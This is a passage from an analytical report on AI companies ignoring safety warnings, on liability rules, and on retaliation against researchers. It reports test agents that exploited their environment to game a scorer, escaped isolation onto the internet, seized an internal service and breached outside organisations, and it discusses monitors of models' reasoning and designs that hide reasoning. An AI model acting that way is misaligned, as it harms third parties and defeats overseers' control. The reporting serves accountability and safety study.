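| US securities supervision | Unreasonable supervision of someone who breaks securities law | Only staff of brokers and similar financial firms |
| Responsible corporate officer | Authority to prevent a violation, even without knowing of it | Mainly products under food and drug law, such as AI medical devices |
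| Delaware oversight | Bad-faith failure to set up monitoring or heed warnings | Directors and officers of companies incorporated in Delaware |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Knowing failure to notify the regulator of a defect | Only companies in the nuclear supply chain |
| UK Senior Managers Regime | Failure to take reasonable steps in one's own area | Only financial firms, including banks that use AI |
| US Sentencing Guidelines | No direct liability; the company's fine depends partly on its discipline | Any company convicted of a federal crime |

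Delaware's duty already matters most because both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated there. Their boards would be unwise to go without a regular process for hearing about dangerous models, since model safety is at least as central to an AI lab as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Executives who run safety or research teams owe a similar duty within their own areas.

The duty is much stricter when the danger involves breaking the law. In 2022 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over an attack in which hackers used its product to reach thousands of customers. The court noted that the shareholders had not accused the company of violating any law, and Delaware judges have been reluctant to hold directors liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks. A board that ignored warnings about a lawful but reckless release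 could make the same defence.

SB 53 narrows that defence for large frontier developers, because directors who knowingly let the company ignore its safety framework would be tolerating a violation of law. SB 53 penalises only the developer, but shareholders could try to recover the company's losses from the directors. Neither an injured member of the public nor the engineer whose warning the board ignored could bring that claim.

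Every other rule on the list that punishes individuals would need new legislation to cover frontier model development in general. Congress or California could copy the nuclear rule fairly easily by requiring each large developer to name an officer who must notify the state within a fixed time once a serious danger has been confirmed. A British-style regime would be harder to build because it needs a regulator with the expertise to judge what steps were reasonable, and California's Office of Emergency Services has no such role.

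## Cases in which warnings at AI companies went unheeded

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented case of an AI company overlooking warnings about its own models. Reporters have seen internal emails, OpenAI has published a chronology, and outside researchers have read the transcripts of the AI agents that carried out the attack. Each source covers a different part of the events, and none fully explains why nobody stopped the tests in time.

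### The emails to OpenAI's executives

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times reported this on 29 September in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

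The reporters read the messages, so the account does not rest only on memory. But the newspaper did not name the people involved, date the emails or say whether they specifically concerned the hacking tests. It is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the newspaper that the company takes all security concerns seriously, has internal channels for safety issues and recognises "a need to move faster" on security. He did not deny the exchange in the reply the newspaper printed. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress later complained that OpenAI had left these warnings out of a letter to them on 31 August.

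The executives replied and gave a reason, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. A release date can be part of a good reason for turning down extra monitoring if someone has also considered how likely the unmonitored tests are to go wrong, but nothing in the reported answer suggests that anyone had. Two employees also told the newspaper that staff had been raising similar concerns for months, and that the company dismissed the concerns or acted on them too slowly.

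### What staff saw in May, June and July

In its technical report on the breach, published on 26 August, OpenAI describes several signs that reached its own staff:

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to | The tests went on |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
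| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | They shut the service down and rebuilt it with fixes; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

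At least two groups of OpenAI staff had seen the message board by the end of June. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that it existed or understand why it mattered. The warning was therefore lost somewhere between the staff who noticed the board and the leaders who made the decisions. This helps explain the decision of 27 June. Suspicious activity during a hacking test can seem like a normal part of the test, but it would have seemed much more worrying to someone who knew that a colleague had caught agents on the internet a month earlier.

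Staff responded quickly. They took the compromised service offline on 5 July and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. But they treated the episode mostly as a software fault and less as evidence of what the agents would try next. NASA had treated foam strikes on the shuttle in much the same way. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

### Whether acting would have prevented the breach

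The case is strongest for the decision to resume testing on 7 July. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to experiments that OpenAI started on 8 July, which launched tens of thousands of agents. If OpenAI had kept its hacking tests off while it worked out why agents had seized control of a service, those agents would not have been running that week, though a similar breach might still have happened later.

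Stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the damage that agents did to OpenAI's software service over the following week. The breach came from later runs, so stopping the test would have helped prevent it only if the interruption had led staff to ask how long agents had been using the message board and who else knew.

Acting on what the team saw in May might have changed the model itself. OpenAI trained the research model that drove most of the attack during the period when agents could reach the message board and the internet. Sabin (2026) explains in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that training sometimes rewarded agents that had exploited weaknesses in their surroundings to finish a task, which can teach a model to do so again. A pause in May could have made this happen less often, but nobody can say by how much.

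The two employees had asked for better monitoring. OpenAI has tested and now runs something close to that, a system that examines a model's written-out reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote in August that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. By late October, Constantin reports, the company was claiming more than 30 hours' warning.

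This is still not proof, because OpenAI ran the replay itself, on an incident it had already studied closely. Replaying one incident also does not show how many false alarms the same monitor would raise in an ordinary month. OpenAI staff did receive alerts, on 27 June and 5 July, and let testing continue or resume. Thirty hours' notice would have prevented the breach only if the person who received it had been willing to stop the test.

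OpenAI could also have prevented the breach in ways unrelated to any warning. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Removing unsolvable tasks would have taken away much of the agents' reason to cheat. OpenAI also found afterwards that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. It had deliberately tested them with fewer safeguards to measure what they could do.

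Of everyone involved, the executives who answered the emails come closest to supervisory inaction. They knew of the concern, presumably had the authority to add monitoring, and cited the schedule as their reason for not adding it. The on-call staff had less information and probably less power, and they seem to have made the kind of honest mistake that non-punitive reporting protects.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

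Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, took no payment and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test's automated scorer worked.

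These findings help explain the agents' behaviour but not the managers'. The review covered 26 June to 13 July and focused on the last week. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes, so it could not establish what happened after the May sighting. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

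METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would determine which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. To judge the managers, investigators would also need emails, on-call records and interviews with the people who decided to carry on.

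### What OpenAI changed

On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, the company calls in staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Columbia investigators had wanted NASA's managers to shift the burden of proof in the same way.

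OpenAI also promised to define who may pause or end a test and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, whether a monitor or an employee notices them. These rules cover warning signs that appear while a model is running. They would not obviously help an employee who writes to an executive beforehand to say that the monitoring is inadequate, as the two employees did.

In September, OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, according to the New York Times. A retrospective review then found other cases that nobody had detected.

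It is also unclear who at OpenAI now sees all the warnings together. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety. Dividing the work could bring risk assessment closer to the engineers who build the models, and people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. But the message board went unrecognised because separate teams each knew only some of the facts, and dividing the work further could make such failures more likely.

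### The lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face hack. His office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that agents had been escaping. Bonta is suing under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

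The state may find it easier to show that the breach was foreseeable than that any particular manager should have stopped it. An executive can foresee that a badly sealed test will eventually go wrong without knowing which test or when. Bonta seeks remedies against the company, while Florida's attorney general sued both Altman and OpenAI in June, before the breach. He alleged that they had suppressed or ignored internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to PBS.

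Both sets of claims remain allegations, but the lawsuits could uncover evidence that reporters and reviewers lacked. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the New York Times headline would be "Exhibit One" in any suit over the agents. The emails behind the headline would be more useful to a court, since they would show what the employees asked for and who refused.

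### Older complaints about OpenAI's security

Some OpenAI staff had complained about the company's security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, five people told Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, The Indian Express). They worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily obtain its technical secrets. For example, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects. Staff told senior leaders and the board about their concerns, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

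In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised. The complaints about security are only loosely related to the alleged crime. Tighter limits on access to code would not have stopped an employee from carrying a recorder into a room, though they might have reduced what he could learn from internal documents, since prosecutors say he used a staff AI tool to find out about executives' travel.

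OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. The complaints may have contributed to this move, but the Hugging Face breach only weeks earlier is a simpler explanation.

Outside researchers also had trouble getting their warnings heard. In July the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, according to messages seen by the New York Times. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that exposed users' chat logs. The report stayed in the official queue until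 Patrick Wardle, one of the foundation's analysts, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. Both reports eventually led to action, but Wardle's did so because he knew whom to contact, which a junior engineer or a new contractor may not.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed the account and that some wanted to tell Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and later said that it contacted the police only about a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, and that it had not thought this user met that standard.

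On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police. It later relaxed its criteria for alerting them, and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account to police under the new rules.

In this case, OpenAI's leaders had a standard that addressed the danger itself, unlike the executives who answered the emails about monitoring. The standard was defensible because many people write violent fiction or vent to a chatbot, and reporting them all would send the police to many harmless users. Its weakness was the requirement that the danger be "imminent", because a person can plan an attack for months.

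A call to the police might not have prevented the shooting, which took place about eight months later. Officers had already visited the household over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which were later returned. At most, a report from OpenAI could have given them a reason to look again.

### Tests run with an outside firm

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, other developers disclosed that their models had also attacked real systems during tests. Anthropic, Meta and Google reported misconfigured tests that involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

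The New York Times reports that the attacks happened without the developers' knowledge, so the failure may have come before there was any warning to ignore. The people who set up a test environment can check for a live internet connection before the test begins, and those who read the transcripts can notice an agent dealing with a company that isn't part of the exercise. When different firms do these two jobs, each can easily assume that the other has checked.

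A duty to report would not have solved this. The 48-hour limit in OpenAI's supplier code, for instance, starts only when the contractor becomes aware of an incident. A duty to test the connection before each run, with a named person at the developer confirming the result, would address the problem more directly. Anthropic temporarily halted external cybersecurity evaluations, a blunter remedy that it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

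### Shane Jones at Microsoft

An earlier case concerned which of two companies was responsible for fixing a product they had both built. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, was testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time when he found that it could produce violent and sexual images despite its safeguards. He reported this inside Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, the maker of the underlying model.

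Jones then published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards, or at least to label it as unsuitable for children. Microsoft kept the product available but soon began blocking some of the prompts he and reporters had highlighted.

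OpenAI said it had investigated Jones's report and that the technique he described did not bypass its safety systems. That may be true of the technique, but users could still produce disturbing images with simple prompts. The speed of Microsoft's change suggests it could have blocked those prompts in December. That speed does not show that the withdrawal Jones wanted was justified, since blocking prompts cost Microsoft far less than taking down a product would have.

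### The warnings that never became news

Published cases are a skewed sample, so they can hide large differences between companies. For example, managers at two labs might each mishandle ten serious warnings in a year, but one lab received 200 warnings and the other only 20. The first lab failed 5% of the time and the second 50%, yet they would look equally bad if the press learned of three failures at each.

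Warnings that managers heeded occasionally make the news. In late September, according to the New York Times, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised security concerns. OpenAI has the worst record of the companies in this section, and outsiders heard of this case largely because it had to explain a cancelled product. If the researchers had persuaded a manager to fix the problem a month earlier, OpenAI would have had no cancellation to announce.

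The record also leaves out managers who rejected a warning and turned out to be right, because reporters sought out people who had predicted the breach and nobody looks for employees who predicted a disaster that never came. Without those cases, it is hard to tell how unreasonable the executives were. Ignoring two emails about monitoring would be easier to excuse if they were among five hundred such emails than if they were among five.

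*Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Sài Gòn Giải Phóng article relaying NBC News, reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times but has made only 27 of these incidents public. Employees may have warned about some of the undisclosed incidents, and managers may have stopped some from becoming worse.

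## Cases in which staff say they were punished for speaking

Three safety researchers at OpenAI and an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, say their employers fired them for raising safety concerns. OpenAI says it fired the researchers for mishandling sensitive information. xAI has given no public reason for firing the engineer. In both disputes, the company holds most of the documents that could show the reason for the firing.

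### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on ways to monitor and control AI models. One of the best available methods is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, co-authored by Wang, arguing that developers should preserve this way of seeing how a model makes decisions.

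By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He told the Wall Street Journal (reprinted in the Hindustan Times) that he sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

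Korbak, meanwhile, became OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face breach. He complained internally that METR would not get enough access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs, and Korbak wrote to him on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang dissented more publicly when she and staff from other major developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

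On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of those chats were set to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The firings became public on 1 October, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*.

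All three deny ever giving OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, denies leaking any of it to The Information.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

The researchers say that OpenAI never told them in writing what sensitive information they had mishandled. Each describes a different conversation.

Korbak says OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, without telling him what he had said or when. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He and Balesni also say OpenAI's leaders cited the two men's use of disappearing messages. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a reprint of an NPR report, Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too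 much to third party safety organizations". He took this to mean OpenAI suspected him of leaking.

Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had needed the inbox for earlier work and had asked the company nearly a year before to remove her access. By her account, she opened one sensitive message by mistake in September, reported it immediately and told nobody what it contained. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

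OpenAI has given only a general account. Its first statement, quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, accused the three of breaking policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". On 9 October the company said it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It has repeatedly denied firing them for speaking out.

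Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from this which information the three mishandled, who received it, or whether the further breach involved all of them. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company, grants that an employer with good reasons may have legal and ethical grounds for not publishing them. But OpenAI could still give its reasons privately to the three, and Balesni has publicly invited it to write to them. A company that expects a lawsuit may prefer to write nothing, even if it has a good case.

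The researchers published a letter on 8 October. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they addressed it to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. In it, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader replied in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

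### What officials asked

In August, after the Hugging Face breach, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) had already written to Altman to demand that no one at OpenAI suffer retaliation for protected whistleblowing or for reporting the company's "unlawful or harmful activities", according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. The letter can support either side, because that much scrutiny gave OpenAI good reason to be sure of its grounds before it fired three well-known safety researchers, but also good reason to want fewer people talking to outsiders.

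On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

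In the days after the 13 November deadline, neither a reply from OpenAI nor a lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public. OpenAI can decline to reply because a letter from members of Congress is not a subpoena. The company did answer an earlier letter about the breach from Congressman Greg Casar, but his office published a follow-up that called its unwillingness to provide the information "deeply concerning".

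### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in a California court on 9 June 2026. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his case in *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026). The claims below about events inside xAI are allegations.

Kim joined in April 2024, when xAI had about thirty employees, and built software that its researchers used to collect training data. In December 2024 the company promoted him, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. That month, after xAI released an image generator for its chatbot, Grok, he complained to Ba and to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, that safety had too few people and resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give usable help with bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed strengthening the tests for biological risks and training Grok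 to refuse dangerous questions. He also told Ba that a study he had begun with Hendrycks in June showed that Grok treated racial groups differently.

Ba allegedly answered such concerns by saying that "AI safety is useless", and on another occasion that "AI will kill us all anyway". According to the complaint, he resisted adding safeguards before the release of Grok 4. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty code, while Kim's lawyers blame clumsy instructions meant to correct a supposed political bias in the model.

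Musk appears in the complaint mostly as an ally who expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, but whose directions Ba ignored. In August 2025, Ba allegedly misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests required by European law, until Musk stepped in. Kim planned to present his findings to xAI's leaders in the week of 15 September. That Monday, Ba called him in, made several accusations, withdrew them and fired him.

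This is an unusual account of retaliation because the employee claims to have been carrying out the chief executive's wishes. It gives Ba a personal motive, since a presentation to the leadership might have exposed his disobedience. It also makes responsibility for Grok harder to assign, because the same complaint says that Musk wanted xAI's models to reject anything he considered "woke", and that xAI adjusted Grok to do so without fixing its underlying bias. If so, some of Grok's problems came from following Musk's wishes.

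Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect, so he relies mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects reports of lawbreaking. His lawyers therefore tie his concerns to particular kinds of law, such as arms control and consumer protection. xAI could reply that asking for better tests and more staff is ordinary professional advice, not a report of a violation. Kim needs only reasonable cause to believe the law was being broken, but a court may accept this more readily for some of his warnings than for others. The alleged deception over European testing comes closest to a clear violation, but to rely on it, Kim would have to show that he reported it.

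Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded to requests for comment, according to *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters article reprinted by Claims Journal. No defence or court ruling seems to have become public since. Ba had left xAI in February for a post at the University of Toronto, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could do the most damage. Kim had just become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded, so xAI's lawyers would probably question Hendrycks's independence if he testified. The lawsuit seeks damages. Kim says he lost equity when xAI dismissed him, according to BAM Law's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*.

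### Telling retaliation from ordinary enforcement

An employee can both raise a genuine safety concern and leak a trade secret. California's contributing-factor test allows for such cases, but managers rarely write down that they want to punish someone for a report, so a court usually has to infer the company's reasons from indirect evidence.

Timing is the easiest kind of evidence to find and to overrate. A dismissal soon after a report looks suspicious, but if someone raises a concern every two weeks, any dismissal will come within two weeks of one. Korbak had objected for months to designs that were harder to monitor, and Kim had complained since the previous December. In such cases it helps to look for something new that happened just before the dismissal. At OpenAI, the new events were the article of 1 September and the leak investigation, which favour the company's account. The planned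 presentation was new at xAI, and it favours Kim's account. xAI could answer that Ba had tolerated Kim's complaints for nine months. Kim could reply that complaining to Ba's superiors was different from complaining to Ba, although he says Musk was already receiving reports of his progress.

An investigator would learn more by comparing how other staff were treated. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI says that it had not approved Signal, but both can be true. OpenAI would have a strong case if it also fired people on its product teams for using Signal with outside contacts, while the researchers would have a strong case if it only warned them. OpenAI's security team called in other employees during the same investigation, and what happened to them matters a great deal. The conduct compared has to be similar, since private messages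 to a suspected leaker are more serious than private messages to a friend. For Kim, the useful comparison is with other managers under Ba who faced the same accusations, whatever those were.

When an employer changes its explanation, people may suspect that none of its explanations is true. OpenAI has added reasons without withdrawing any, and its first statement was broad enough to cover both the Signal messages and Wang's access to the inbox. Its later remark that the access was no problem comes closest to a contradiction, but it could mean that the company objected to something Wang did with the access, which she denies. Kim says a supervisor made accusations and dropped them within one meeting. His account would be strong evidence if a colleague or a recording confirmed it, but so far it rests on his word, and xAI has offered no explanation to compare with it.

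Written records could settle much of this. If OpenAI authorised Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt in writing, the wording would show whether Balesni exceeded that authorisation. The researchers' letter says they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and those people can confirm or deny it. Wang's requests to remove her access should still be in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI can't use the deleted Signal messages to prove a leak, and Korbak and Balesni can't use them to prove their innocence unless Greenblatt kept copies.

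Kim's promotion shows that xAI valued his work in December 2024, but not that it still did nine months later. His complaint dates most of the warnings only to "in or around" a particular month. Emails, presentation slides or messages to Musk would establish the order of events much more firmly.

The two cases also differ legally. Kim says that his employer punished him for speaking inside the company, which section 1102.5 covers if he was reporting a violation. The OpenAI researchers spoke both inside and outside their company. If the evidence showed that OpenAI fired Korbak only for unapproved conversations with Greenblatt, and not for his internal objections, many people would still say that it had punished him for speaking about safety. But a California court might well find no illegal retaliation, because the state's whistleblower laws do not list outside researchers among the people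 he could safely tell.

### Earlier cases

Wang says that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. In an interview that year, he said OpenAI accused him of leaking because he had sent three outside researchers a document on safety and security for comment, after removing what he thought was sensitive. He says the real reason for his dismissal was that he had taken security concerns to the board. OpenAI said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

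The two cases are strikingly similar, but the similarity does not show which side is right in either. Such disputes would arise at a company that often punishes dissent, but also at one that enforces strict secrecy on researchers used to showing drafts to colleagues elsewhere. One difference is that OpenAI, by Aschenbrenner's account, told him exactly what he had done. Mowshowitz thinks telling him made the company look worse and may explain why it has said so little about the three.

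The order of events alone can also mislead readers about why someone was fired. *OpenAI Recklessness Shows Need for State AI Laws* (2026), a February press release from the advocacy group Demand Progress, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive after she warned about a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Readers may infer from "after" that she was fired because of the warning, and an advocacy group has no reason to discourage that inference in a press release.

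The cases collected by AIWI cover more companies, though not only AI developers. The six named cases are:

- Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter;
- Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal documents from Facebook;
- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China;
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla;
- Shane Jones, who reported on Microsoft's image generator;
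- Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over her research.

Punishment is central to only some of these cases. Krupski faced surveillance and sanctions, won two legal cases and about £10,000, and remains unemployed. AIWI says that Google pushed Gebru out, whereas Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. AIWI could have recorded this kind of disagreement if it had contacted the companies. Three of the six people founded organisations that work on AI accountability, and one still works for the company they complained about.

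AIWI drew on news reports, congressional records, company documents and the whistleblowers' own accounts, so it could include only cases that had become public. It asked the whistleblowers to review their stories. All sixteen anonymous cases reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI says that in each one the internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem, which is roughly what one would expect from any set of leaks. OpenAI accounts for six of the anonymous cases and xAI for five. That may reflect how the two companies treat staff, but reporters also cover OpenAI and Musk's companies more than most.

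One anonymous report says that xAI's safety organisation had two or three people for most of 2025. This fits Kim's complaint about resources, although the two accounts may come from the same circle of colleagues. Another anonymous report says that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal Slack messages, emails and documents, and used it to identify employees who had access to leaked information. It is not known whether OpenAI used the tool in the 2026 investigation. Such a search would tend to pick out safety researchers even if they had leaked nothing, because they often need to read other teams' work.

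### Trade secrets and outside advice

AI companies have reason to guard the designs of their models, because the idea behind a new architecture may fit in a text message, while stealing a trained model requires copying an enormous file. Secrecy can also serve safety, because if rivals learn that a less transparent design works better, some will copy it. When The Information published its story about Astra, Pachocki worried that it might start a race across the industry to build models that nobody can monitor.

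But the design was also what worried the researchers. Outside experts can discuss in general terms whether companies should avoid models that hide their reasoning, as Greenblatt did with the version of the proposal that Balesni says he had stripped of secrets. They cannot judge whether a particular company is building such a model unless somebody describes the model to them. OpenAI agrees that keeping models monitorable requires an industry-wide commitment, but competitors have little reason to trust that commitment if no outsider may look at the designs it covers.

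The companies limit the access they give METR under its new arrangements. Anthropic's offer covers its hardware, offices and internal tools, but excludes model architectures because it considers the risk of leaks too high. OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, and METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. This access is still valuable. According to the Italian site Punto Informatico, METR found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, which OpenAI presumably wants to fix. A decision to make a model harder to monitor in exchange for better performance is more sensitive, and an evaluator who can't see the architecture is likely to miss it.

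Anthropic could show the designs to a few METR researchers and bind them to the same secrecy as its own employees. This would only slightly increase the number of people who know the designs. But METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a researcher who has seen one company's architecture can't forget it when she visits the other. If METR has enough researchers, using different ones for each company would reduce the risk.

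Staff also need clear rules on what they may say to an evaluator, and Korbak wants companies to write them. The simplest would name the approved contacts, topics and channels. A channel with a permanent log would protect an honest researcher from a later accusation of leaking. Korbak lacked that protection because he used Signal with disappearing messages. But a log would also have let managers read what he told METR about them. A company could limit that by letting its security team open the log only with approval from outside the management chain, such as from a board committee.

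Without such rules, careful employees will probably say less than the company would allow. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and OpenAI's staff have mostly kept quiet in public, which could mean fear, agreement with the company or a wish to stay out of it. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and that many of its researchers already worked productively with safety organisations, but it did not say what those researchers may tell the organisations.

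## Theory of why staff stay silent and managers sit on reports

An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs after raising concerns may keep quiet about a danger she believes is real. Her manager may believe a warning and still do nothing. Economists explain such behaviour by comparing what each person expects to gain and lose from each choice, which can help identify rules that might change that behaviour.

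### The reporter's choice

In a simple model, an employee reports a danger if:

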